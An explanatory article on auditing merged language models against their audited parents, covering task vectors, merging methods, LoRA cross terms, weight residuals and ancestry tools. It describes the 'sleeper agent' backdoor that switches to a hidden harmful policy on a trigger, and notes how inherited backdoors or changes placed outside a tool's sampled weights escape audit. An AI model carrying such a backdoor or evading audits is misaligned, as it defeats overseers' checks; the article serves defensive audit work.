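# Auditing a merged model by comparing it with its audited parents

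## What is a merged model, and what does it mean to audit one by its differences?

Model merging makes a new neural network out of existing ones by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a network responds to an input. It usually involves no further training, so a laptop without a graphics card is enough to combine two published language models. Auditing a model takes much more time and money, so auditors who have already examined the models that went into a merge would like to examine only what the merge changed.

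A small experiment illustrates this problem. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model with about a billion weights. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into helping with something harmful. They then merged the two versions in equal parts, using four standard methods, and gave every model the same tests.

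| Model (scores in %, from Choudhary and colleagues) | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Parent 1, the grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Parent 2, the refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merge by linear averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merge by SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
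| Merge by DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Suppose each parent had come with an audit report. An auditor might have approved the grader for sorting prompts but not for talking to the public, because it refuses almost nothing. The auditor might have approved the refuser for chat, with a warning that it refuses a quarter of harmless requests. A company then wants to ship the linear merge, which refuses jailbreaks nearly as well as the refuser but grades worse than random guessing. Someone has to decide which tests to rerun, and reading the two old reports would not have led them to expect this result.

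### Weights, task vectors and adapters

Fine-tuning takes a trained model, the base model, and trains it further on a narrower set of examples. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave a name to the resulting displacement. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the base and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is the difference, entry by entry:

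τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding τ₁ back to the base at full strength reproduces the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it moves the base's weights in the opposite direction. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted that task vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little damage to fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. So a task vector carries a behaviour that one can add to a model or subtract from it.

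Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route called low-rank adaptation. The engineer freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an add-on, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. In a rank-16 adapter for that matrix, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. Their product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix and can change every entry of W₀, but along at most 16 independent directions. Engineers can ship the adapter as a separate small file or compute W once and store that. Anyone who has both W and W₀ can recover the change by subtraction.

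### How the merging methods work

The simplest merge is a weighted average. With mixing weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to one,

θₘ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂

Task arithmetic instead adds scaled task vectors to the base, and its scaling factors need not add up to one:

θₘ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

If we write each parent as θ₀ + τ, the first formula becomes the second, with λ equal to α. An equal average of two fine-tunes therefore contains each one's change at half strength, but the parents' audits covered those changes only at full strength.

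Adapters are easy to merge incorrectly. Adding the two products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, is ordinary task arithmetic. Adding the thin matrices first and then multiplying gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, two terms that appear in neither audited adapter.

Both formulas require parents with the same architecture and, in practice, the same base. Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Fine-tunes of one base tend to stay in the same low-error region of parameter space, so weighted averages of their parameters usually work too. Networks trained separately from scratch may compute similar things with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated units.

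Three other methods are common. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) moves from one parent to the other along an arc, which keeps the overall size of the weights from shrinking. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) describes TIES as a method with three steps. It drops the insignificant entries of each task vector, picks a dominant sign wherever the parents change a weight in opposite directions, and merges only the entries that agree with that sign. DARE deletes entries of a task vector at random and scales up the rest to compensate. DARE-TIES then applies TIES to the remaining entries.

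SLERP's arc is almost straight for fine-tunes of one base, so it scored within half a point of plain averaging on every test in the table. Individual weights in TIES and DARE merges depart further from a simple mixture, though Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, found one DARE-TIES merge close enough to a mixture that they could recover the proportions from its weights.

Choudhary and colleagues point to the difference in size between the two task vectors to explain why the grader's skill disappeared. The refuser had trained on about 29 times as much data as the grader, and its task vector was four to five times as large in every layer. Conflict between the vectors seems a less likely cause, because they were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Ilharco and colleagues had also found task vectors for different image tasks to be nearly perpendicular, and adding pairs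 of them kept 98.9 per cent of the specialists' accuracy on average.

They tested this by retraining the refuser on a sample matched to the grader's data. The DARE-TIES merge then shifted in the opposite direction, to 20.0 per cent on grading and 29.2 per cent on refusal, while the other three methods still failed at grading. Training-set size therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but the smaller set also produced a weaker refuser, so the test does not isolate the effect of size. Ilharco and colleagues also tuned their scaling factors on held-out data, whereas all the merges in the table gave each parent a fixed weight of one half.

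Most of these choices are recorded in a file. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used toolkit in which the user writes a short configuration naming the method, the input models and the parameters, either for the whole network or layer by layer. The merge's recipe is this declared list of parents, method and mixing weights. With DARE, the recipe should also include the random seed, because the exact weights can't be reproduced without it. An auditor has to check whether a published model matches its recipe.

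### What an audit establishes

An audit establishes how a model with one fixed set of weights behaved on the auditors' tests under stated conditions, such as the system prompt, the sampling settings and the tools the model could use. If the weights change, the findings are evidence about a related model. They may still be good evidence about the new one, and how much of the parents' audits an auditor can reuse depends on how similar the merged model is to its parents.

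A merged model's scores can fall outside the range of its parents' scores. When Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model with the chat version of Llama 2, their SLERP merge beat both parents on all six benchmarks they report. Sigrist and Waldis merged an instruction-following 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a mathematics or a coding model of the same size. Their merges mostly scored between the two parents, but those made with TIES and DARE-TIES often scored below both. The Gemma merges kept one skill and lost the other. These results on real merges do not give an auditor a rule that can be applied without testing.

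Audits can also miss a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, a "sleeper agent" that acts normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. An auditor who never tries 2024 won't see the harmful behaviour. The sleeper agent is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a known unusual behaviour so that they can measure whether an audit method finds it.

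Any audit by differences can miss a backdoor inherited from a parent. If the parent's auditors missed the backdoor and the merge preserves it, comparing the merged model with that parent won't reveal it, because both models have it.

### Reviewing a model by its changes

The idea of auditing by comparison came out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) reported that Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI was working on "model diffing", a systematic way to find how models differ in terms of high-level concepts. The intended use was to follow one model through its training. The post also describes an "auditing game", a precursor of the model organism test. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher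 then has to work out what the first did by looking only at the inside of the altered network.

The comparison with software appeared in print later, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a 2024 research note from Anthropic. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues wrote that "we review software in terms of incremental diffs" and suggested reviewing a model's safety by how it has changed from a model already deployed. They credit the Clarity team with stating the problem in 2018. Their tool, the crosscoder, is a dictionary of internal features trained on several models at once.

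They were optimistic because of evidence that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes to a mostly unchanged network. That evidence concerns a base model and its fine-tune, not a merge. The analogy with code also makes neural networks seem easier to audit than they are, because a programmer can read the changed lines of a program, whereas a changed weight means nothing by itself. Even in code, two branches can each pass their tests and still fail when combined.

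### Where to look, and what to compare with

Barez and colleagues define model diffing as the search for differences in features (a network's internal concepts) or circuits (its internal computations). A broader definition suits an audit, covering any method of describing how related models differ. An auditor can look for differences in the weights, activations or outputs.

Comparing weights requires no test inputs and captures every change to the model, but the changes are hard to interpret. Choudhary and colleagues found that their merges still relied on 49 to 65 per cent of the attention heads (small processing units within each layer) that the grader had needed, yet none of the merges could grade. They describe the damage within those heads as "invisible to aggregate weight statistics".

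Activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for each token, or piece of text, can reveal things that its answers do not. According to Barez and colleagues, a simple detector built without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly by reading the sleeper agent's activations. However, the detector can react to the trigger only if someone feeds it in, and the test was on a fine-tuned model.

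Sigrist and Waldis studied merges of instruction-tuned and mathematics models. They could usually recover more information about word forms and sentence structure from the merged models' activations than from either parent's, but the merged models' benchmark scores mostly stayed between the parents'. A change in activations is therefore a reason to test the model's behaviour, though it may have no effect on the answers.

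Users encounter a model through its outputs, which include the text and the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token before those scores become probabilities. Comparing the outputs of a merged model and its parents can reveal differences only on the inputs the auditors test.

Whichever of these the auditor examines, the auditor needs a reference point to compare the merge with. For an ordinary fine-tune of an audited base, the base is enough, because it is the starting point, the only parent and the audited model. In a merge these are different models, and the choice of reference point changes the finding, as the linear merge in the table shows.

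Compared with the base model, the merged model looks like an improvement. Its refusal of jailbreaks rises from 28.7 to 81.1 per cent, and its grading score rises from 0.3 to 12.7. The audit still needs the base, because the parents' task vectors are measured from it, but the base could barely grade, so comparing the merged model with it can't show whether merging lost a parent's grading ability.

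Comparing the merged model with each parent shows the loss in grading, which falls from 77.0 per cent in the grader to 12.7 per cent in the merged model. It also shows many differences that are expected. For example, the merged model refuses a hundred times as many jailbreaks as the grader, which is unsurprising after merging in a model that refuses them.

To separate expected differences from unexpected ones, the auditor needs to know what mixture the declared recipe should produce. For weights, the auditor can compute this exactly by running the recipe again, then subtract the result from the merged model's weights. The difference is the residual, the part of the weights that the recipe does not explain. Choudhary and colleagues ran their own merges, so their residual should be zero apart from rounding.

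Outputs have no such exact formula, because a network's answers are not a linear function of its weights. A crude estimate is the midpoint of the parents' scores, which is 38.9 per cent for grading and 44.4 per cent for refusal. The merged model scored 26 points below the midpoint for grading and 37 points above it for refusal. Gaps like these are interaction effects, changes in the merged model's behaviour that are not the sum of the changes in its parents. They appeared in a merge that followed its recipe exactly, so checking the weights against the recipe would not have caught them.

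The predicted mixture also could not replace the other two reference points, because a merge that exactly matched the midpoint would show no interaction effect but would still have lost half of the grader's accuracy.

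## Is the model really the merge its maker describes?

Before checking a merge against its recipe, an auditor should confirm that the parent files are the ones that passed the audit, for example by comparing their cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if anything in a file changes). The auditor can then rebuild the merge from the recipe and compute the residual, which is the difference between the supplied model's weights and the rebuilt model's weights.

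Here is the check on a model with only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task vector of parent 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Task vector of parent 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rebuilt merge (half of each task vector) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Supplied model | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Residual (supplied minus rebuilt) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Neither parent changed the third weight, so no mixture of the two could have moved it to 1.05. The maker may have trained the model a little more after merging, or merged in a third model without disclosing it. Subtracting the base instead of the rebuilt merge would give (0.1, 0.2, 0.05), which doesn't distinguish the undeclared change from the changes that the merge explains.

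The auditor should compare the residual's size with the size of the declared change, because almost any change is small next to the full weights. Here the residual is under 3 per cent as large as the supplied model's weights but 22 per cent as large as the change the recipe declares. The changes made by real fine-tuning are also small relative to the weights. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, found that the chat model Qwen3-1.7B differs from its base by about 9 per cent in a typical weight matrix. A residual of 1 per cent in such a model would be about a tenth as large as the whole change from base to chat model.

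### Innocent causes of a residual

Rounding leaves a small residual in most merges, even when the maker has described them accurately. Many published models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128, or about 0.008. Saving the supplied model in this format would turn 1.1 into 1.1016 and 1.2 into 1.2031. If the auditor kept the rebuilt merge at full precision, the residual would be about (0.002, 0.003, 0.047). Rounding can change a number by at most half a step, or about 0.004, so it can explain the first two differences but not the third. Rounding the rebuilt merge in the same way removes the first two.

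DARE can leave a much larger residual, because two runs with different random seeds delete different entries of each task vector. When DARE keeps 60 per cent of the entries (a density of 0.6), the typical difference between the two outputs is slightly larger than the task vector. An auditor who rebuilds a DARE merge with the wrong seed will therefore see a residual of about that size even if the maker's description is true. Makers can easily omit the seed. The DARE-TIES example in Hugging Face's *Model merging* guide sets the mixing weights and the density but no seed, and the function it calls has no documented seed argument.

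An auditor can do some checking even without the seed. If the maker of the three-weight model had used plain DARE at a density of 0.5, which doubles the surviving entries, the first weight could only be 1 or 1.2, the second 1 or 1.4, and the third 1, so no seed could produce a weight of 1.05. In a real model, rounding makes the permitted values less exact, so this works better as a spot check than as a proof.

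Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, also changes nearly every weight. Ritch's tool Spanner measures the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for equivalent weights to about 1.57 for unrelated models. An 8-bit copy of a model was 0.020 from the original and a 4-bit copy was 0.258, while the median distance between a fine-tuned model and its parent was 0.141 across 59 pairs. The residual of a 4-bit model could therefore hide an entire fine-tune. The auditor can ask for the unquantized weights, or quantize the rebuilt merge with the same software and settings before subtracting.

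A model's maker can also reorder the hidden units inside a layer without changing what the layer computes. Thakur and Khoury (2026) did this to public fine-tunes from four model families in *Training Leaves Traces*, and an ordinary cosine comparison with the base lost more than 93 per cent of its signal each time. Subtraction would fail in the same way, because it also compares weights by position. Merging does not require reordering units, so an auditor who finds that they have been reordered should ask why.

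### Recovering a missing recipe

Often an auditor has no recipe to run. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, documented no parents. Their tool modelDNA, released in July 2026, takes a merged model and a list of candidate parents and estimates the mixing weights.

The tool first samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each weight matrix, or about 3 per cent of a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size and on a fixed seed, so they are the same in every model of the same shape. Sampling a 7-billion-parameter model requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

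If the whole merged model is a weighted sum of its parents, so is any sample of it. Write y for the merged model's sampled weights, x₀ for the base's and x₁ and x₂ for the parents':

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Least squares finds the mixing weights α that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Without further conditions it works badly, as the three-weight model shows. The best fit is 0.425 of the base, 0.25 of parent 1 and 0.375 of parent 2. This reproduces the supplied model perfectly, but the mixing weights are wrong and absorb the undeclared 0.05.

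A real fit has about 500,000 sampled numbers and only a few unknowns, so it could not absorb a change this neatly. But small errors in the data still cause large changes in the fitted coefficients, because the columns of the regression are nearly identical. They are the parents' weights, which share a base and point in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.99 or more.

Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the mixing weights to add up to one. The base's share is then whatever the parents leave, and the equation becomes

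y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

The differences on the right are the parents' task vectors. These are usually close to perpendicular, so the fit can distinguish them. In the three-weight model, it correctly recovers the recipe, 0.5 and 0.5, and leaves the 0.05 as the residual. If two task vectors have a correlation above 0.95, the tool warns that it cannot reliably separate their contributions.

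An inferred recipe is still a weaker test than a declared one. Suppose someone had secretly added 0.02 to the first weight instead of changing the third. The fit would give 0.6 of parent 1, 0.5 of parent 2 and −0.1 of the base, with no residual. Any undeclared change along a parent's task vector looks like a larger share of that parent, and we can detect it only by checking the model against a declared recipe.

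The fit returns mixing weights even for models that are not merges, so modelDNA uses a separate statistic to detect merges. This statistic, residual shrink, is the share of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. The overall match can't be used because the shared base makes almost any mixture look excellent. Residual shrink is close to 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge that someone fine-tuned afterwards, and about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune of one candidate. The last value is above zero because adding an irrelevant second parent always reduces the error a little. modelDNA reports a merge only when residual shrink is 0.30 or above.

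That threshold is suitable for deciding whether a model is a merge. An auditor also wants to know whether the model was changed after the merge, and a merge with later fine-tuning still passes at 0.4. A "merge" verdict means that a mixture of the parents explains the weights clearly better than a single parent does, but the model may still contain unaudited training.

### Three merges with published recipes

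Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three public 7-billion-parameter models, all descended from Mistral 7B.

NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes in proportions that change from layer to layer, in opposite directions for the attention and feed-forward (MLP) matrices. The layer-by-layer estimates of these proportions correlated with the published curves at r = 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices. The estimates were visibly wrong only in the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical, so no method could separate them.

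Fitting a single pair of mixing weights to the whole network gave 0.644 and 0.356 and removed 78 per cent of the error. An auditor who saw only those two weights would miss that some layers come almost entirely from one parent. This variation between layers probably accounts for part of the remaining 22 per cent, since one pair of weights cannot describe it.

Monarch-7B is a DARE-TIES merge of three fine-tunes with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, a maximum error of 0.011, but its verdict was "ambiguous". DARE's random deletions added noise about as large as the task vectors, which limited the residual shrink to 0.219. Two of the parents also had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, so the tool warned about dividing the credit between them. The estimates were accurate despite these problems, but an auditor without the published recipe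 could not have known that.

AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch a weight of 1.000 and reported a single parent. When the candidates included AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors but not Monarch, the fit spread the weight among them and gave one grandparent 0.44. The residual shrink was too low for a "merge" verdict, but the mixing weights still looked like a merge recipe, even though nobody had used that recipe.

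The method therefore depends on a good list of candidates, and the tool does not yet suggest one. Its separate scanning mode flags a likely merge only when the parents come from different model families, but most merges combine models from the same family. For AlphaMonarch, it identified only the correct family. Three successes within one family are weak evidence that the method works for other architectures or for recipes with many parents.

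This method cannot identify the source model in distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. If a maker fine-tuned a merge on a third model's answers, a residual would show that the weights had changed, but nothing in the weights would link them to the third model.

When a copy of a base model is quantized to 4 bits or fewer, modelDNA classifies it as a fine-tune, with a note that it may be a copy. It made the opposite error with Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune that it classified as a quantized copy because training had changed the weights so little that their cosine similarity with the base was 0.9998.

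Someone could also evade the tool deliberately. Its code and sampling positions are public, so anyone could work out which 97 per cent of a large matrix it never reads and make changes there. The full residual check covers every weight, so it doesn't have this gap.

### Merging adapters

With LoRA adapters, a list of parents and mixing weights does not determine the merged model, because adapters can be added in more than one way. Each adapter changes a layer by the product BA of two thin matrices, or factors. A detects certain patterns in the layer's input, and B turns them into a change in the layer's output. Adding the products keeps only changes that the parents' auditors have seen, but adding the factors before multiplying them also introduces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. In B₁A₂, the input patterns that adapter 2 detects produce output changes that adapter 1 learned, a connection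 that nobody trained or audited.

The cross terms are also arbitrary. Reversing the sign of both B₁ and A₁ leaves their product unchanged, so adapter 1 behaves exactly as before. Its audit still applies, and no behavioural test could detect the change. But the reversal flips the sign of both cross terms, so adding the factors gives a different merged model.

PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, documents eleven ways to combine adapters of the kind that Hu and colleagues introduced. The three basic ways give different results even for two tiny rank-1 adapters, each with a mixing weight of 1. The first adapter has factors B₁ = (1, 0) and A₁ = (1, 0), whose product is the matrix [1, 0; 0, 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. The second has factors B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (0, 0.5), whose product is [0, 0; 0, 0.5].

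| PEFT option | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `cat` | Places the factors side by side, which adds the products exactly | [1, 0; 0, 0.5] |
| `svd` (the default) | Adds the products, then keeps only the strongest directions | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| `linear` | Adds the factors, then multiplies | [1, 0.5; 1, 0.5] |

Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* says that the `linear` method works on A and B "instead of their product BA". It also says that the `cat` method behaves as if both original adapters were active, and recommends trying it first. However, `cat` produces a larger adapter, whose rank is the sum of the parents' ranks.

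The default, `svd`, avoids cross terms but can lose part of a parent. Unless the user sets a rank, it keeps only as many directions as the highest-rank parent has. Two rank-16 adapters can together change a matrix along 32 directions, but the default keeps only the strongest 16. In the tiny example, it deletes the weaker adapter completely, which would remove a model's safety training if that adapter held it.

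The TIES and DARE options come in two versions as well. Those ending in `_svd` work on the products, and the others trim or delete entries of the separate factors. PEFT also accepts negative mixing weights, which subtract an adapter's effect. A usable recipe for an adapter merge therefore must include the exact option, the output rank and the sign of every mixing weight.

The option's name may not be enough to tell how the adapters were merged if the maker used other software. Ludwig's *Multi-Adapter PEFT* page describes a merging feature that calls the same PEFT function, but it defines `linear` as a "weighted sum of LoRA weight deltas", which most readers would take to mean a weighted sum of the products of A and B. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* guide, written for a different library, warns that A and B depend strongly on each other and gives several ways to combine them.

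The 2025 paper *LoRA Merging with SVD* reports that cross terms degrade the merged model's performance in practice, and that merging the products works better. This finding doesn't show whether cross terms also create unsafe behaviour.

An auditor can address this by computing two differences from the released merge. Subtracting the merge that PEFT would build from the stated recipe shows whether the maker followed that recipe. Subtracting the exact weighted sum of the parents' LoRA products shows what the merge method added or removed. If the maker followed a `linear` recipe, the first difference is zero and the second consists of the cross terms, which are new material to audit.

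### Tests of ancestry

Several other tools published in 2026 show that models are related but do not recover the merge recipe. They are most useful earlier, for checking that the declared base and parents are plausible.

Ritch's Spanner can compare models of different sizes and with different vocabularies. In an audit of 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, it found two models that appeared unrelated to their listed parents. It also found eight training runs labeled as descendants of Qwen3-1.7B that were far closer to the base version, at a distance of about 0.004, compared with 0.287 from the listed parent. A mistake like that would spoil a merge audit, because every task vector would be measured from the wrong model.

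However, Spanner's distance does not identify a merge. The median distance between merged models and their parents was 0.146, almost the same as the 0.141 for fine-tunes. The distance also does not show which of two models came first.

Thakur and Khoury's test has the advantage that reordering hidden units does not affect its score. Fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants of small GPT-2 models scored at least 0.855 out of 1, while distilled students scored about 0.002. Thakur and Khoury also tested linear merges of small networks, mixing each reference network with an independently trained one. The score rose with the reference's share of the mixture (rank correlation 0.96), but it cannot be converted into mixing weights. Language-model merges also differ from the merges they tested, because they normally combine related models.

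*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer which of two models came first by using a third model from the same family. The changes that lead from a parent to two of its children are nearly perpendicular, whereas the changes that lead from one child to its parent and to its sibling overlap, because both undo that child's own training. Choosing the model with less overlap as the parent was correct in 95.3 per cent of decisions across 176 language models. Those models were bases and their fine-tuned descendants, so the result doesn't establish how well the rule works on merges, which have more than one parent.

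### What a zero residual proves

If the residual is zero in every matrix, apart from rounding, the supplied model's weights contain no undeclared changes, such as later fine-tuning or a hidden extra parent. This holds even if the maker is dishonest, provided that the auditor rebuilt the merge from the audited parents and compared every weight, including the small normalization and bias vectors.

The residual does not cover the files that accompany the weights, so a different tokenizer or default system prompt can change a model's answers while the residual stays at zero. A zero residual also does not mean that the merged model behaves as its parents did. The Gemma merges, for example, lost their grading ability.

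## What do the size and rank of a weight change tell an auditor?

When the residual is not zero, the auditor has to decide which parts of it to investigate first. The auditor faces a similar choice even when the merge follows its recipe exactly, because one parent may have changed the weights much more than the other. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 200 large weight matrices, so auditors reduce the change in each one to a few numbers that describe how large it is and how many directions it acts along.

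### Measuring the change to one matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. If ΔW is the difference between two versions of a weight matrix, then

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece connects one direction v in the layer's input to one direction u in its output. The singular value σ is the strength of that connection, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions.

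Suppose a 3 by 3 change has singular values 4, 1 and 1. The table compares it with a change whose three singular values are equal.

| Measure | How to compute it | Singular values 4, 1, 1 | Singular values 2.45, 2.45, 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Count the nonzero singular values | 3 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | Square root of the sum of their squares | √18 ≈ 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Spectral norm | Take the largest | 4 | 2.45 |
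| Stable rank | Squared Frobenius norm ÷ squared spectral norm | 18/16 = 1.125 | 3 |

The two changes have the same Frobenius norm, so they have the same typical effect on inputs of length 1 pointing in random directions. But in the worst case, an input of length 1 along v₁ moves the first layer's output by 4, while no input of that length can move the second layer's output by more than 2.45. The first change has a stable rank of 1.125, which means that one direction accounts for most of it.

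Stable rank is more useful than rank for real models because rounding leaves many tiny singular values. Adding a hundred singular values of 0.01 to the first matrix would raise its rank from 3 to 103, but its stable rank would still be about 1.126.

None of these measures depends on the inputs the layer receives in use. If real prompts almost never produce an input along v₁, the largest singular value has little effect on the model's answers.

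### The rank of an adapter merge

A rank-16 LoRA adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix produces a change with 16.8 million entries, but the auditor doesn't need to decompose all of them. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a standard shortcut called QR factorization. It writes each thin matrix as a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, times a small square matrix R:

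B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, so BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by the Q matrices preserves lengths, so the nonzero singular values of BA are those of the 16 by 16 matrix in the middle.

The auditor should measure the product BA rather than B and A separately, because doubling B and halving A changes both of their norms but leaves the adapter's behaviour the same. The auditor should also include the adapter's scaling setting α, since software usually multiplies BA by α divided by the rank. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is, the effect in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely. One of its set-ups uses a single rank-1 adapter with α = 256, so leaving out the multiplier would make that adapter's weight change look 256 times smaller than it is.

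Placing the factors of two rank-16 adapters side by side, as PEFT's `cat` option does, shows why the rank of their exact sum is limited:

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = [B₁ B₂] [A₁; A₂]

The two adapters' combined weight change is the product of a matrix with 32 columns and a matrix with 32 rows, so its rank is at most 32. An auditor can use this limit to quickly check a merge saved as full weights. If the difference from the base has 40 singular values clearly above the rounding noise, the two declared adapters alone can't have produced it.

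Passing this check proves much less, because someone could add an undeclared change within the same 32 directions. PEFT's `linear` option also passes, since its product has rank at most 16 even though it contains the unaudited cross terms. The check is unreliable for merges that set individual entries of the products to zero, as DARE and TIES can, because this can raise the rank. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix of ones has rank 1, but setting one entry to zero raises its rank to 2.

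### Counting changed weights

Rank is also different from the number of weights that changed. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of a 4096 by 4096 matrix is a full-rank change to only 4096 weights, while adding 1 to every entry is a rank-1 change to all 16.8 million.

This matters for parents trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good answers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL left 68.5 to 96 per cent of weights unchanged in the public models they examined. In the four models whose ranks they report, the changes still had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank.

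Even the count of unchanged weights depends on the tolerance used. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77.4 per cent of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a mathematics model, are the same as in its base. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 53.8 per cent for the same two models. Wu and colleagues ignore any change up to 0.00001, which can hide real changes to very small weights. Zhu and colleagues scale their tolerance to each weight, so they detect every change in the stored bfloat16 value. They also found that most of the apparent sparsity of the changes disappeared when they raised the learning rate, because the larger updates were no longer lost to rounding.

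Parents that change few of the same weights can still merge badly. Wu and colleagues merged DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, with a coding model trained from the same base. Only 1.92 per cent of the weights had moved in opposite directions, and 66 per cent were unchanged in both parents. On the HumanEval coding test, the mathematics parent scored 32.9 per cent and the coding parent 36.6 per cent, but their linear merge scored 15.2 per cent.

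Merges of other models in the same study had very different results. Two 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on worked examples scored 86.8 and 86.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and their linear merge scored 94.2. Two RL-trained models scored 87.3 and 90.8, but their merge scored 82.4, below the base model's 86.0.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to RL runs that find separate, nearly perpendicular "shortcuts" in the weights. Perpendicular changes can't be the whole explanation, because the image models that Ilharco and colleagues merged also had nearly perpendicular task vectors but kept almost all their accuracy. An auditor therefore can't take low overlap or a cosine near zero as evidence that a merge is safe.

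### Size in the Gemma merge

The merge of the Gemma harm grader and refuser is the clearest case here of a size difference that an auditor could have noticed in advance. Its linear version scored far above the parents' midpoint for refusal and far below it for grading. Choudhary and colleagues measured the norm of each parent's weight change in all 26 layers. The refuser's norms were between 0.84 and 1.41, and the grader's between 0.20 and 0.35. An auditor can compute these norms without running any prompts, and they would have been a reason to test the grader's skill first.

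Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a formula for what happens when two perpendicular task vectors differ in length. If the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, the cosines between their sum and each vector are

- with the longer vector: 1/√(1 + δ²)
- with the shorter vector: δ/√(1 + δ²)

With δ = 1/4, roughly the ratio in the Gemma merge, the cosines are 0.97 and 0.24, so the combined change has almost the same direction as the refuser's change.

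Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the merged model will behave like the parent with the longer task vector. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because an equal average contains half of the grader's change however large the refuser's change is. For grading to fail, either half of the grader's change must be too little, or the refuser's change must interfere on medical prompts. An auditor could distinguish the two by adding half of the grader's task vector to the base model, with nothing from the refuser, and testing whether the result can grade.

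Refusal could plausibly interfere with grading, because a model that refuses a prompt does not grade it. The size of a weight change also directly affects the merge in TIES and DARE-TIES, which use it to choose between conflicting changes. The refuser's sign prevailed in 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts.

The rerun with matched training data weakens the explanation based on size alone, because grading improved only in the DARE-TIES merge. The smaller training set did reduce the share of the refuser's weights that moved by more than 0.002, from 0.10 to 0.002 per cent.

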